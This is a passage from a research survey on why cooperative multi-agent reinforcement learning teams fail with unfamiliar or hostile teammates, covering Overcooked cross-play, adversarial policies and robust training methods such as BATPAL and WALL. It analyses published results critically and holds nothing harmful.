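| Kitchen | Standard: self-play | Standard: cross-play | Gap | Augmented: self-play | Augmented: cross-play | Gap |
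|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 259 | 257 | 2 | 259 | 255 | 4 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 278 | 278 | 0 | 277 | 276 | 1 |
| Forced Coordination | 199 | 138 | 61 | 200 | 193 | 8 |
| Counter Circuit | 163 | 59 | 104 | 184 | 140 | 44 |
| Coordination Ring | 214 | 96 | 118 | 269 | 198 | 71 |

The gap almost disappeared in Forced Coordination, where some standard pairs of strangers delivered almost nothing but every augmented pair did well. In the last two kitchens, the average cross-play score more than doubled and no augmented pair failed completely. Since no agent had trained with a stranger, these results are strong evidence that much of the original loss came from poor state coverage.

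The paper's own figures don't support its claim that the gap nearly closed in every kitchen. State augmentation left 42 percent of the gap in Counter Circuit and 60 percent in Coordination Ring. Part of the gap in Coordination Ring remains because self-play improved too. Some augmented agents found a more efficient way of working that earned around 300 points, and a partner that hasn't learned it may be unable to join in. Coordination Ring also has two equally good strategies, so some of the remaining gap could come from incompatible conventions.

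The test also favored state augmentation. The ten policies paired in cross-play were the same ten whose mixed games had filled the buffer, so each agent had trained on the states its test partners tended to produce. Sharing one buffer also made their training data more alike, which could have led them toward similar conventions. Pairing each agent with an eleventh policy that had contributed nothing to the buffer would show how much of the gain carries over to an unfamiliar partner.

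The size of the original gap also depends on training details. In *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking*, IPPO agents had a gap of 246 points in Coordination Ring and 66 in Cramped Room, where Gessler and colleagues found almost none. Agents trained with fictitious co-play, which uses a varied population of partners, had gaps of 7 points or less. This method introduces new states and new partners together, so we can't tell from its success which of them was missing.

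### An earlier test with hand-made kitchens

Several years before this experiment, researchers suspected that Overcooked agents lacked practice in unusual states. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Collaborative Agents*, Knott, Carroll and colleagues (2021) borrowed unit tests from software engineering, which check a program on specific difficult inputs. They placed agents in situations where the right action was obvious and counted how often the agents took it.

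Their tests check how an agent handles states separately from how it handles partners, which roughly matches the two explanations examined here. In a state test, someone has left a finished soup on a counter, and the agent should deliver it whoever its partner is. In a partner test, the partner insists on delivering its own soup, and the agent should move out of the way. Other tests require memory because the agent has to notice over time that its partner is standing still or acting at random, and then take over the partner's tasks.

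None of the trained agents scored above 65 percent overall, although all of them had memory and had practiced with models of human players. They failed many tests that a different policy would have passed. A hand-designed planner passed 86 percent of the state tests, 95 percent of the partner tests and 75 percent of the memory tests, even though it had almost no memory.

Knott and colleagues then started training episodes from states recorded in games between people. The agents passed more tests of almost every kind, including those about partners. But their reward with 20 new models of human players stayed the same or fell, depending on which kind of human model they had trained with. Varied starting states had made the agents better at handling odd situations but not at playing with ordinary partners.

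Gessler and colleagues saw cross-play scores rise with a similar remedy, perhaps because their self-play agents had more to gain. Those agents had only met states that they and their copies produced, while Knott and colleagues' agents had already trained with models of people. The source of the states may also matter because, as Knott and colleagues suggested, human games may not contain the situations that arise when a person plays with a learned agent.

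### Recipes that only one cook can see

Gessler and colleagues built OvercookedV2 to test what happens when agents need to exchange information, which success in the original kitchens doesn't show. Each cook sees only nearby parts of the kitchen, the game chooses recipes at random, and in the new test kitchens only one cook can see which dish to make. A correct dish earns 20 points and a wrong one loses 20.

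The kitchens differ in how the other cook can find out the recipe. In Grounded Coordination, the informed cook can press a button that briefly displays the recipe but deducts points. In Test Time, there is no button, but both cooks learn whether a delivered dish was right, so they could work out a code by trial and error. Demo Cook has neither the button nor this feedback, so the informed cook can show the recipe only through its actions, such as putting the right ingredient in the pot.

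The researchers gave the agents a new network with memory and trained them with and without state augmentation:

| Kitchen | Standard: self-play | Standard: cross-play | Gap | Augmented: self-play | Augmented: cross-play | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grounded Coordination Simple | 154 | −55 | 210 | 156 | −17 | 176 |
| Grounded Coordination Ring | 164 | −12 | 175 | 165 | −16 | 183 |
| Test Time Simple | 145 | −81 | 220 | 161 | −55 | 230 |
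| Test Time Wide | 194 | −30 | 220 | 137 | −12 | 142 |
| Demo Cook Simple | 172 | 36 | 138 | 170 | 112 | 54 |
| Demo Cook Wide | 195 | 40 | 140 | 192 | 60 | 138 |

With strangers, most of these pairs scored below zero, so they would have done better by standing still. In Test Time Simple, a score of −81 means that a pair delivered about four more wrong dishes than right ones in each episode. Recordings of the games show that this happened because agents that had trained together used arbitrary signals, such as placing an ingredient on the middle counter. A stranger either stopped working or kept delivering the wrong dish.

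State augmentation helped much less here than in the original kitchens. In Grounded Coordination Ring, the gap between self-play and cross-play scores grew slightly, from 175 to 183 points. In Test Time Wide it shrank by 78 points, but mainly because self-play scores fell by 57, while cross-play scores rose by only 18. In Test Time Simple, the published gap grew from 220 to 230, but subtracting the average scores gives a fall from 226 to 216. The direction of this change is therefore doubtful, though the gap remains above 200 points by either calculation.

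Demo Cook Simple is the exception. Its gap fell from 138 to 54 points because the cross-play score rose from 36 to 112.

Two methods designed for unfamiliar partners did not solve the new kitchens either. Other-play, which relabeled the ingredients during training, had average cross-play scores close to zero in the Grounded Coordination and Test Time kitchens. Fictitious co-play scored highest with unfamiliar partners in those four kitchens, but its best score was 46.

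### Why more states cannot explain a signal

A small change to the Button Game shows what state augmentation can't supply. Suppose that button $a$ now lights bulb $a$ whichever animal Alice sees. If cats and dogs are equally common, the probability of a cat when bulb $b$ comes on is

$$P(\text{cat} \mid b) = \frac{\pi_A(b \mid \text{cat})}{\pi_A(b \mid \text{cat}) + \pi_A(b \mid \text{dog})}$$

Here $\pi_A(b \mid \text{cat})$ is the probability that Alice presses button $b$ when she sees a cat. In this version, the answer depends only on her policy, whereas in the original game the wiring fixed it whatever her policy was. If one Alice presses button 3 for a cat and another presses it for a dog, a Bob who has seen bulb 3 a million times with one of them will misread it every time with the other.

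Starting an episode from a stranger's state doesn't teach the agent to interpret the stranger's signals. The kitchen may contain an onion that a stranger placed on the counter as a signal, but ten policies can use the same onion to mean different recipes. The buffer also stores only a snapshot of the game, without the earlier actions that might have revealed what the stranger meant. The agent then plays the rest of the episode with its own copy, which uses familiar signals, so it is never rewarded for working out what a stranger means.

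In Demo Cook, the counterpart to the original Button Game's wiring is that an agent must pick up the right ingredients to cook the right dish, whatever its training partner was like. *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) accordingly describes Demo Cook Simple as a test of inferring the dish from the ingredients that the partner carries and puts in the pot. An agent needs no private code to read this clue, but it needs practice recognizing it when the partner moves or times its actions differently. State augmentation can provide that practice.

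The remedy hardly helped in Demo Cook Wide, and the reason is less clear. A larger kitchen may give training partners more ways to send arbitrary signals before the cooking starts, or the buffer may have covered too few of the kitchen's states. The published scores don't distinguish between these possibilities.

### Settling on a convention during the game

In November 2026, Chirra and colleagues showed that players can do well with a stranger in the Test Time kitchens. They repeated their Hanabi experiment in OvercookedV2, asking language models to write programs that would play well with independently written partners. If no player could do well with a stranger there, the kitchens would be poor evidence about conventions.

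In Test Time Simple, programs by Claude Fable 5.1 scored 174 in self-play and 172 in cross-play, where they were paired with programs from separate sessions. In Test Time Wide, they scored 231 and 218. In all six kitchens, programs by each of the four main models tested scored higher in cross-play than any trained agent reported by Gessler and colleagues. Some gaps between self-play and cross-play remained. Programs by Claude Opus 5, for example, dropped from 209 in self-play to 120 in cross-play in Test Time Wide.

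The programs succeeded partly by agreeing on a convention while they played. Some signaled which convention they would use, checked whether the partner was following it, and switched conventions if it wasn't. Since all these partners were also written to adapt, the result doesn't show that a program could coordinate with a partner that keeps to a fixed private convention.

Chirra and colleagues also changed only the goal, asking the same models to maximize the self-play score instead. The more capable models then wrote programs that scored higher in self-play but had a larger cross-play gap. A lack of skill can't explain the larger gap, because the same models wrote compatible programs when asked to. It probably arises because the best-scoring program for a fixed partner relies on details that a new partner won't share.

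The models may have started with shared knowledge of how people cook or how the benchmark works. That can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-6 Astra couldn't name any of the six kitchens, yet its programs beat every trained agent in cross-play.

Incompatible conventions therefore account for most of the loss when a partner has information that the agent needs. The loss remains when agents practice in more states, but it largely disappears when policies are designed to reach agreement with a stranger. This is still a distribution shift in the broad sense, because the partner behaves differently than partners did in training. But the shift is in what familiar observations mean, so more practice in unfamiliar states is the wrong remedy.

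### Failures when nobody deviates

Scores show only what a team achieved, so some researchers have looked inside the agents' networks for signs of trouble. *Testing for Coordination Failures in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* does this for teams in which every member follows its trained policy. The agents share a reward, so they should expect about the same return from the same situation. The paper's method, called DisQ, measures how much their expectations differ:

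$$D(s) = \sum_{i<j} \Big|\max_{a} Q_i(o_i, a) - \max_{a} Q_j(o_j, a)\Big|$$

If one agent's best action has an estimated value of 100 and the other's has 20, $D(s)$ is 80. DisQ flags a starting state when its $D(s)$ is higher than in about 90 percent of ordinary starting states. It then runs only the episodes that begin in flagged states, to save testing time.

In a task where a speaker guides a listener to a landmark, the failure range was defined so that 5 percent of randomly tested episodes fell in it. A search that combined DisQ with a genetic algorithm, which mutates promising starting positions, raised this share to 18 percent for agents with a shared network and 23 percent for agents with separate networks. Disagreement can therefore help testers find weak spots. To test whether it accompanies failures in general, the paper uses 5,000 random episodes for each type of team in two games.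 The games are Simple Spread, in which two agents have to cover two landmarks, and Knight Wizard Zombies, in which a knight and a wizard hold off zombies.

| Game and networks | Failures | Disagreement at the start | Disagreement only later | No disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple Spread, shared | 233 | 16% | 10% | 74% |
| Simple Spread, separate | 291 | 22% | 59% | 18% |
| Knight Wizard Zombies, shared | 261 | 11% | 4% | 85% |
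| Knight Wizard Zombies, separate | 266 | 6% | 31% | 63% |

For agents with separate networks in Simple Spread, the disagreement passed the threshold at some point in 82 percent of failed episodes and 38 percent of other episodes. For agents with a shared network, the figures were 26 and 25 percent. Agents that share a network can disagree only because they observe different things, so they may make the same errors without disagreeing. However, the two kinds of team also trained for very different lengths of time.

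These results show that a team can do unusually badly even when no teammate deviates, but they don't establish why. The test drew starting positions from the normal range, so the failures needn't involve unfamiliar states. Some positions are harder than others, and the paper has no best-response baseline to show how well a team could have done from each. The paper also acknowledges that a low return could come from poor coordination or from a single agent's mistake. Collisions were more common in failed episodes, but in Simple Spread fewer than half of those episodes had one.

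### Winning by lying on the ground

*Adversarial Policies* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2019) looked for unusual activity in networks that someone was trying to mislead. The experiments used contests between two simulated robots, so the results are not direct evidence about teams. The robots had trained by self-play for at least 680 million time steps. The researchers then froze one robot's policy and trained a new opponent against it for 20 million time steps.

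In one contest, a runner tries to get past a blocker. The original blocker won 47 percent of the time, and the new one won 86 percent. The new blocker stayed on the ground in a contorted position, and the runner fell over without being touched.

To test whether seeing the blocker caused the runner's losses, the researchers hid the blocker's real position from the runner and showed it a fixed, normal-looking one instead. The runner then beat the blocker that lay on the ground in 99 percent of games. Against the normal blocker, it lost 78 percent of games, up from 47 percent when it could see. The attacker had exploited the same information that helped the runner against a normal opponent.

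This resembles the drone experiment by Zeng and colleagues, in which the controller that received its teammates' states handled a teammate's failure worse. Gleave and colleagues found that attacks worked better in a wrestling game where the opponent's body supplied 24 of the victim's inputs than in a version where it supplied 15. The two versions used different bodies, so the comparison is imperfect, but it suggests that information about others brings risk as well as benefit.

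The researchers then recorded the victims' activations, the numbers that a network's inner layers produce as it processes an input. They fitted a statistical model to the activations from games against a normal opponent and used it to judge how unusual other activations were. The trained attacker caused the most unusual activations in the victims, which seems to support the idea that policies fail because they are far outside their training distribution.

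A comparison with random opponents weakens that conclusion. Opponents that moved at random made the victim's activations almost as unusual as the attacker did, but they won less than 1 percent of games in wrestling and in the blocking contest. In a penalty shootout, random and motionless opponents won as many as 30 to 50 percent. Unusual activations alone therefore did not make most victims fail. In wrestling between humanoid robots, even normal opponents from other training runs made the victim's activations as unusual as a random opponent did.

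The attacker had found the few unusual inputs that led to very bad actions. Training the runner further against this attacker cut the attacker's win rate from 87 to about 10 percent, but a newly trained attacker won at least as often as the original had. The new attacker won by tripping the runner, so the extra training may have removed the runner's weakness to confusing positions but not its other weaknesses.

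### A hostile member inside a team

In 2022, Liu, McCalmon and colleagues applied this idea to cooperative teams in *Weaponizing Actions in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. They controlled one agent and chose actions intended to change its teammates' behavior as much as possible. They tested this on MADDPG teams in two simple movement games and a QMIX team of three Marines on SMAC. Their strongest attack reduced the team's reward by about 33 percent in one movement game, 87 percent in the other and up to 89.6 percent on SMAC.

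The paper describes the attack as pushing the activations of the teammates' networks "off distribution", but it never measures activations. It reports rewards, win rates, distances and replays. *The Security and Robustness of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning (MARL) Algorithms* (Liu, 2023) gives the same attack results and doesn't measure activations either. The experiments show that the attacks did harm, but the explanation in terms of activations remains a hypothesis.

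One of the movement games gives some evidence of a failure to adapt. Three agents try to cover three landmarks, and they normally occupy an average of 1.61 at a time. If each agent contributes equally, losing one should leave about 1.07. When the attackers controlled one agent throughout, the average fell to between 0.49 and 0.69, so the other two agents seem to have done worse as well. In one replay, a teammate spent the rest of the episode standing between two empty landmarks. The hostile agent may also have got in the way, so this calculation can't show exactly how much of the drop came from a failure to adapt.

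When the deviation lasted for the whole episode, random actions did about as much harm as the three other attacks with full access to the team's policies. Random actions left 0.50 landmarks covered, compared with 0.49 to 0.57 for the others. On SMAC, every attack reduced the win rate to zero. The choice of actions mattered more when attackers controlled the agent only a quarter of the time. Random actions then left 1.31 landmarks covered, while the attack that predicted teammates' reactions left 1.01.

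Random behavior was probably more harmful here than in most of the robot contests because a random teammate also stops doing its share of the work. A random opponent in a contest is just weak, so a victim can lose to it only by making serious mistakes. The contests therefore better isolate mistakes in the victim's response, and most of the damage in them depended on choosing the right deviation. Random behavior can be enough to make a cooperative team collapse, but a deliberate search for weaknesses can expose mistakes that random testing misses.

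### Friendly strangers and hostile ones

The results from Overcooked may not apply to hostile teammates. A cross-play partner is still trying to deliver the right dish, even if its route or signals differ. A hostile cook could stand in front of the delivery counter. Knott and colleagues point out that this would guarantee a score of zero, so neither varied starting states nor a better convention could prevent any of the loss.

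A subtler attacker could undo the benefit of state augmentation. The buffer contains only states that pairs of willing cooks reached while trying to make soup. An attacker could look for situations that no such pair would produce, in which the agent would have had no practice. It could also imitate a normal partner until the agent trusted its signals, then use them to send the agent after the wrong ingredients.

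## Experiments that add deviating teammates to training

If cooperative policies break because training never includes lasting deviations, adding such deviations to training should fix the problem. Zhao and colleagues' crash training clearly helped in some battles but hardly at all in others. Later studies also train the deviating teammate, so that it keeps finding new weaknesses as the team improves.

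### Why a hostile training partner can teach the wrong lesson

Agents that share a reward have no incentive to expose a teammate's weakness, because doing so lowers their own return. Designers can reward one agent for lowering the team's return, but that agent may make the task impossible, and its teammates then learn nothing useful.

*Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (Lauffer, Shah and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a small game. The learner chooses A or B. Its partner has one action that suits A, another that suits B, and a third, E, that gives both players −1 whatever the learner does. A partner rewarded for harming the learner always picks E, so no change in the learner's policy can improve its score.

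Their remedy is to require that the hostile partner be rational, meaning that its policy $\pi_i$ is the best response to at least one policy its teammates might have:

$$\pi_i \in \mathrm{BR}(\pi'_{-i}) \quad \text{for some } \pi'_{-i}$$

This rules out E. If the learner always plays A, the worst rational partner plays the action that suits B, so the learner has a reason to play B more often. The learner ends up choosing A and B equally often, which guarantees an average of at least 0.5 with any rational partner.

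To enforce the rule, Lauffer and colleagues train the hostile partner only to score well with a helper called a manipulator. The manipulator chooses its behavior so that the partner, in adapting to it, becomes a bad match for the learner. The partner also plays some training episodes with the learner. Otherwise the partner might do badly with the learner just because the learner was unfamiliar, and the manipulator could exploit that instead of finding a real clash of strategies.

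Lauffer and colleagues report that their algorithms avoided sabotage and outperformed existing methods in several cooperative games. But a broken or malicious teammate's behavior may not be a best response to any partner, so their training is better suited to unfamiliar teammates with different habits than to faulty or malicious ones.

Training with a hostile partner can also make a policy too cautious. Suppose a robot in the lifting game always trains with a partner that does whatever hurts it most. Its safest policy is to lift 41 percent of the time, which earns −1.8 points on average whatever the partner does. Two robots trained this way would score −1.8 together instead of 10. Requiring the partner to be rational wouldn't prevent this, because lifting and stopping are each the best response to some partner.

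A robot that can tell its partners apart does much better. In the ten-round game, the cautious robot averages about −18 with any partner, compared with 100 or 26 for the robot that lifts until it sees a stop. (A saboteur could still make the adaptable robot lose every round by stopping once and then lifting.)

Early methods differed in how many hostile teammates they used. M3DDPG (2019) trained each agent as if all the others were hostile. In *Resilient Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Value Decomposition*, Phan, Belzner and colleagues (2021) point out that agents may learn little this way if the task is too hard for one agent alone. Their method, RADAR, randomly picks a new share of hostile agents in each phase of training and alternates between updating the hostile agents and the cooperative ones. It sums individual values separately for each side, as in VDN, because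 a sum works for any number of agents.

Phan and colleagues tested RADAR with cooperative and hostile agents from separate training runs. They report that it had better worst-case performance than other methods against varying numbers of hostile agents, and that it stayed competitive when everyone cooperated. The second result is notable because RADAR rounds up the number of hostile agents, so practically every training episode should contain at least one.

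### Inferring whether a teammate is hostile

In *Byzantine Robust Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning as a Bayesian Game*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2023) train agents to recognize a hostile teammate. In half of the training episodes, everyone cooperates. In the rest, one randomly chosen agent is hostile throughout, and the others don't know which. Each agent has a belief network that uses the agent's own observations to estimate who is hostile, and the policy takes this estimate as an extra input. The belief network learns from the correct answer, which is available only during training.

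The aim is a policy that does as well as possible given what the agent has seen so far:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\theta \sim p(\theta \mid H)}\Big[\min_{\hat\pi} V_\theta(s)\Big]$$

Here $\theta$ records which agent, if any, is hostile, $H$ is the agent's history, and $\hat\pi$ is the attacker's policy. Li and colleagues compare their method, EIR-MAPPO, with EAR-MAPPO, which trains with the same kind of hostile teammates but has no belief network, so it must find one policy that does well on average over all values of $\theta$. In a third version, the agents are told the true $\theta$, even during testing.

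After training, the researchers froze each team and trained a new attacker against each of its members in turn. EIR-MAPPO came close to the highest reward reachable under attack in all three tasks: a repeated matrix game, a food-gathering game and a SMAC battle. It did as well as the version that was given the identity of hostile agents. When everyone cooperated, it scored about the same as ordinary MAPPO. However, the researchers had saved versions that became more robust without losing cooperative reward, which favors finding little loss in cooperative performance.

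In the SMAC battle, four Marines fought three enemies, so with one Marine hostile, the three loyal Marines faced an equal force. Ordinary MAPPO agents lost under attack. They didn't concentrate their fire or retreat out of range when hurt. EIR-MAPPO agents did both, and a healthy Marine moved forward to shield two weakened ones. The battle was therefore winnable, and the ordinary team failed to adapt.

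This doesn't prove that the MAPPO agents failed because they misread their teammate. The ordinary team had four Marines against three enemies, so it may never have needed these skills in training. Adding a hostile teammate also made the training battles harder.

The comparison with EAR-MAPPO addresses this because its agents had similar practice. They sometimes stepped back out of range but split their fire between two enemies. In one battle, the hostile Marine moved forward and two loyal ones retreated as if it were coming to protect them. The enemy then killed another weakened Marine. The loyal agents seem to have failed to recognize the deviation. However, according to the published settings, the policy network had no memory, so only the belief network could use past observations. Part of the gain may therefore come from memory in general.

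The gains extended to deviations that the agents had not trained with, including random actions, attacks developed against other teams and noise in one agent's observations. Averaged over all attack types, EIR-MAPPO scored about 6 percent higher than the other methods in the matrix and food games and 25 percent higher in the SMAC battle.

### Practicing with mild and severe attackers

A team that trains only against the most damaging attacker may respond badly to a milder one. Kazari and Dán (2026), in *Bayesian Robust Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Against Unknown Adversaries*, therefore train against attackers of several strengths. Their method, BATPAL, rates an attacker by how much it harms an ordinary trained team:

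$$\eta = \frac{V_{\max} - V}{V_{\max} - V_{\min}}$$

$V$ is the team's return with this attacker, $V_{\max}$ is its return with no attacker, and $V_{\min}$ is the lowest return any attacker could cause. BATPAL divides this scale into four ranges, looks for the most harmful attacker within each, and trains the team against all of them. A belief network estimates which member is hostile and how severe the attack is.

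Kazari and Dán also train a specialist team for each attacker, a control that most attack experiments lack. Each specialist team practices with its attacker and knows the attacker's type, which gives an approximate best-response baseline. The table shows scores without attacks and average scores under three attacks that none of MAPPO, EIR-MAPPO and BATPAL had trained with. Scores are win rates for the two battles and rescaled returns for the other tasks.

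| Task | MAPPO, no attack | EIR-MAPPO, no attack | BATPAL, no attack | MAPPO, attacked | EIR-MAPPO, attacked | BATPAL, attacked | Specialist, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gathering food | 0.97 | 0.59 | 1.00 | 0.28 | 0.24 | 0.49 | 0.58 |
| Covering landmarks | 0.99 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.58 | 0.49 | 0.73 | 0.78 |
| 2 Stalkers and 3 Zealots | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.16 | 0.39 | 0.65 | 0.83 |
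| 10 mixed units | 1.00 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.45 | 0.72 | 0.88 | 0.91 |

The third row helps answer whether four units were too few to win, which Lin and colleagues' attack on the same map left open. When one member tried to minimize the team's reward, the MAPPO team in this study won no battles, while the specialist team won 75 percent, so most of the MAPPO team's losses were avoidable.

BATPAL closed between 70 and 93 percent of the gap between the ordinary team and the specialist, with no visible loss in performance when everyone cooperated. This is the best evidence so far that training with lasting deviations fixes much of the failure to adapt, including to attacks not seen in training. Every team appears to have faced the same attackers, though, so an attacker trained against BATPAL might do more damage.

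EIR-MAPPO did much worse here than in its original tests. It scored below ordinary MAPPO under attack in two tasks, and its food-gathering score dropped even without an attack. The tasks differed from the original ones, and Kazari and Dán may not have tuned it as carefully as their own method. Still, the results show that training with hostile teammates doesn't always help and can reduce performance.

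They also tested versions of BATPAL with parts removed or changed. These are the results for the team of two Stalkers and three Zealots, with win rates under attack averaged over three attacks that BATPAL had not trained with:

| Training | No attack | Attacked |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary MAPPO | 96% | 6% |
| Four fixed attackers | 94% | 25% |
| BATPAL without beliefs | 96% | 33% |
| BATPAL with the true type supplied | 100% | 38% |
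| BATPAL | 98% | 58% |

Training against attackers without a belief network raised the win rate from 6 to 33 percent, and adding the belief network raised it to 58 percent. Each step also accounted for about half of the gain in the landmark task. In that task, leaving out the belief network also lowered the score from 1.00 to 0.81 when everyone cooperated, which is consistent with agents playing too cautiously with cooperative teammates when they can't tell them from attackers.

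Letting the agents estimate the type helped more than telling them the true one. Kazari and Dán explain that the type describes only how severe an attack is, not what the attacker does, so two attacks of the same type may need different responses. A learned estimate can be uncertain or change during the episode, which may make it more useful when no type fits well.

The team trained with four fixed attackers won only 25 percent of battles, although those attackers differed in how much harm they did and how conspicuously they behaved. A few examples of lasting deviation were evidently not enough. In BATPAL, the attackers kept learning throughout training, so the team could not rely on responses to a few familiar attackers.

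### Short disturbances at the worst moments

An attacker that is always active can make agents too cautious, so Mguni, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Robust Multi-Agent Policies via Selective Adversarial Fault Induction*, train an extra agent to decide when a fault is worth causing. In their method, MARTA, this "Switcher" observes the whole team and chooses at each step which agent should fail, if any. A second program chooses the faulty agent's actions, either at random or to do as much harm as possible. The Switcher maximizes

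$$-\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t \big(r_t + c\, z_t\big)\Big]$$

where $r_t$ is the team's reward, $c$ is the cost of causing a fault, and $z_t$ is 1 when it causes one and 0 otherwise. A higher cost makes it more selective. In a traffic game, it learned to cause faults mainly at intersections and where cars entered or left the map.

Teams trained with MARTA did better than ordinary teams when both faced faults. With QMIX, the average return rose from 0.65 to 0.94 in a food-gathering game and from 395 to 480 in a pursuit game. In a three-unit SMACv2 battle, it rose from 1.14 to 2.45, but if the maximum was SMAC's usual 20, both teams still played badly. Each result comes from three training runs.

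The learned Switcher produced much better teams than one that caused faults at random, so the timing of faults matters, not just their presence. Mguni and colleagues also compared MARTA with EIR-MAPPO. The two did about equally well when one fixed agent was prone to faults, but MARTA did better when any agent could fail at any step. The second test broke EIR-MAPPO's training assumption that at most one agent is hostile and that it stays the same throughout an episode.

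MARTA provides less evidence about lasting deviations than its results might suggest, because faults in its tests occurred independently at each time step, with probabilities of 0.1 to 0.6. They were therefore usually brief, like exploration noise. The main comparisons also all included faults, so they don't show whether the training reduced performance when every agent worked.

*Wolfpack Adversarial Attack for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) introduces an attack that forces one randomly chosen agent to take a harmful action and then, for the next few steps, disturbs the teammates likely to help it. To find these teammates, the method calculates whose action values would change most in response to the first disturbance. It also predicts when an attack would do the most damage. In most of the reported settings, an attack lasted four steps and happened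 once or twice per battle.

Their training method, WALL, exposes a team to this attack. Lee and colleagues compared it with ordinary QMIX, training with random disturbances, and ROMANCE, an earlier method that uses a varied set of attackers, each aimed at one agent at a time. These are average win rates over six SMAC maps:

| Training | No attack | Random attack | Varied single-agent attacks | Wolfpack attack |
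|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary QMIX | 98.7% | 78.6% | 69.6% | 39.4% |
| Random disturbances | 99.3% | 89.4% | 76.9% | 63.5% |
| ROMANCE | 97.0% | 87.8% | 87.5% | 59.1% |
| WALL | 99.4% | 95.9% | 93.6% | 93.4% |

WALL also improved performance against the other two attacks, outperforming even the methods trained on them. But teams trained on single-agent or random attacks still lost many battles under the Wolfpack attack. Earlier comparisons of single-agent and all-agent disturbances also found that training on one kind may not prepare a team for another, so the choice of training attack matters a great deal.

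More damaging attacks didn't always produce better training. With eight Marines, disturbing three helpers made the team most robust, but disturbing four made learning worse. Choosing the first victim at random generally made teams more robust than always choosing the agent whose disturbance would hurt most, apparently because the team faced a wider range of situations.

### Coverage, recognition or safer plans

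Training with deviating teammates takes agents into unfamiliar states. It can also teach them to recognize that a teammate has changed, and lead the team to choose plans that still work if one member fails.

The Wolfpack results suggest that agents can gain much without recognizing a lasting deviation. Each disturbance ended after a few steps, so agents had little to gain from detecting a permanent change in a teammate. In a replay, WALL agents moved back to protect disturbed teammates, which is consistent with having practiced recovery from unusual states. They may also have learned to depend less on any one member from the start.

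Li and colleagues (EIR-MAPPO) and Kazari and Dán (BATPAL) give the clearest evidence for recognition, because they removed the belief network while keeping the hostile teammates. But BATPAL's policy takes the agent's history as input along with the belief, so the version without beliefs may also have learned some recognition. The half of the gain that remained without beliefs could come from this recognition, wider state coverage or safer plans.

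Scores without attacks are a weak test of whether teams trained with deviating teammates play more safely. Most of these teams scored about as well as ordinary ones, whereas a safer plan might be expected to earn less when everyone cooperates. But many of them win nearly every battle, and a win rate near 100 percent can hide a slower or more defensive style of play. Comparing how the two groups move before any deviation begins would be more informative.

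No study here separates the effect of covering more states from the effect of learning safer plans, but a version of state augmentation could. Researchers could record states from games with a hostile teammate, then start training episodes from those states with every agent cooperating. If the resulting team did as well as BATPAL against a real attacker, unfamiliar states would explain most of the original failure. If it did no better than ordinary MAPPO, agents would need to practice with a deviating teammate.
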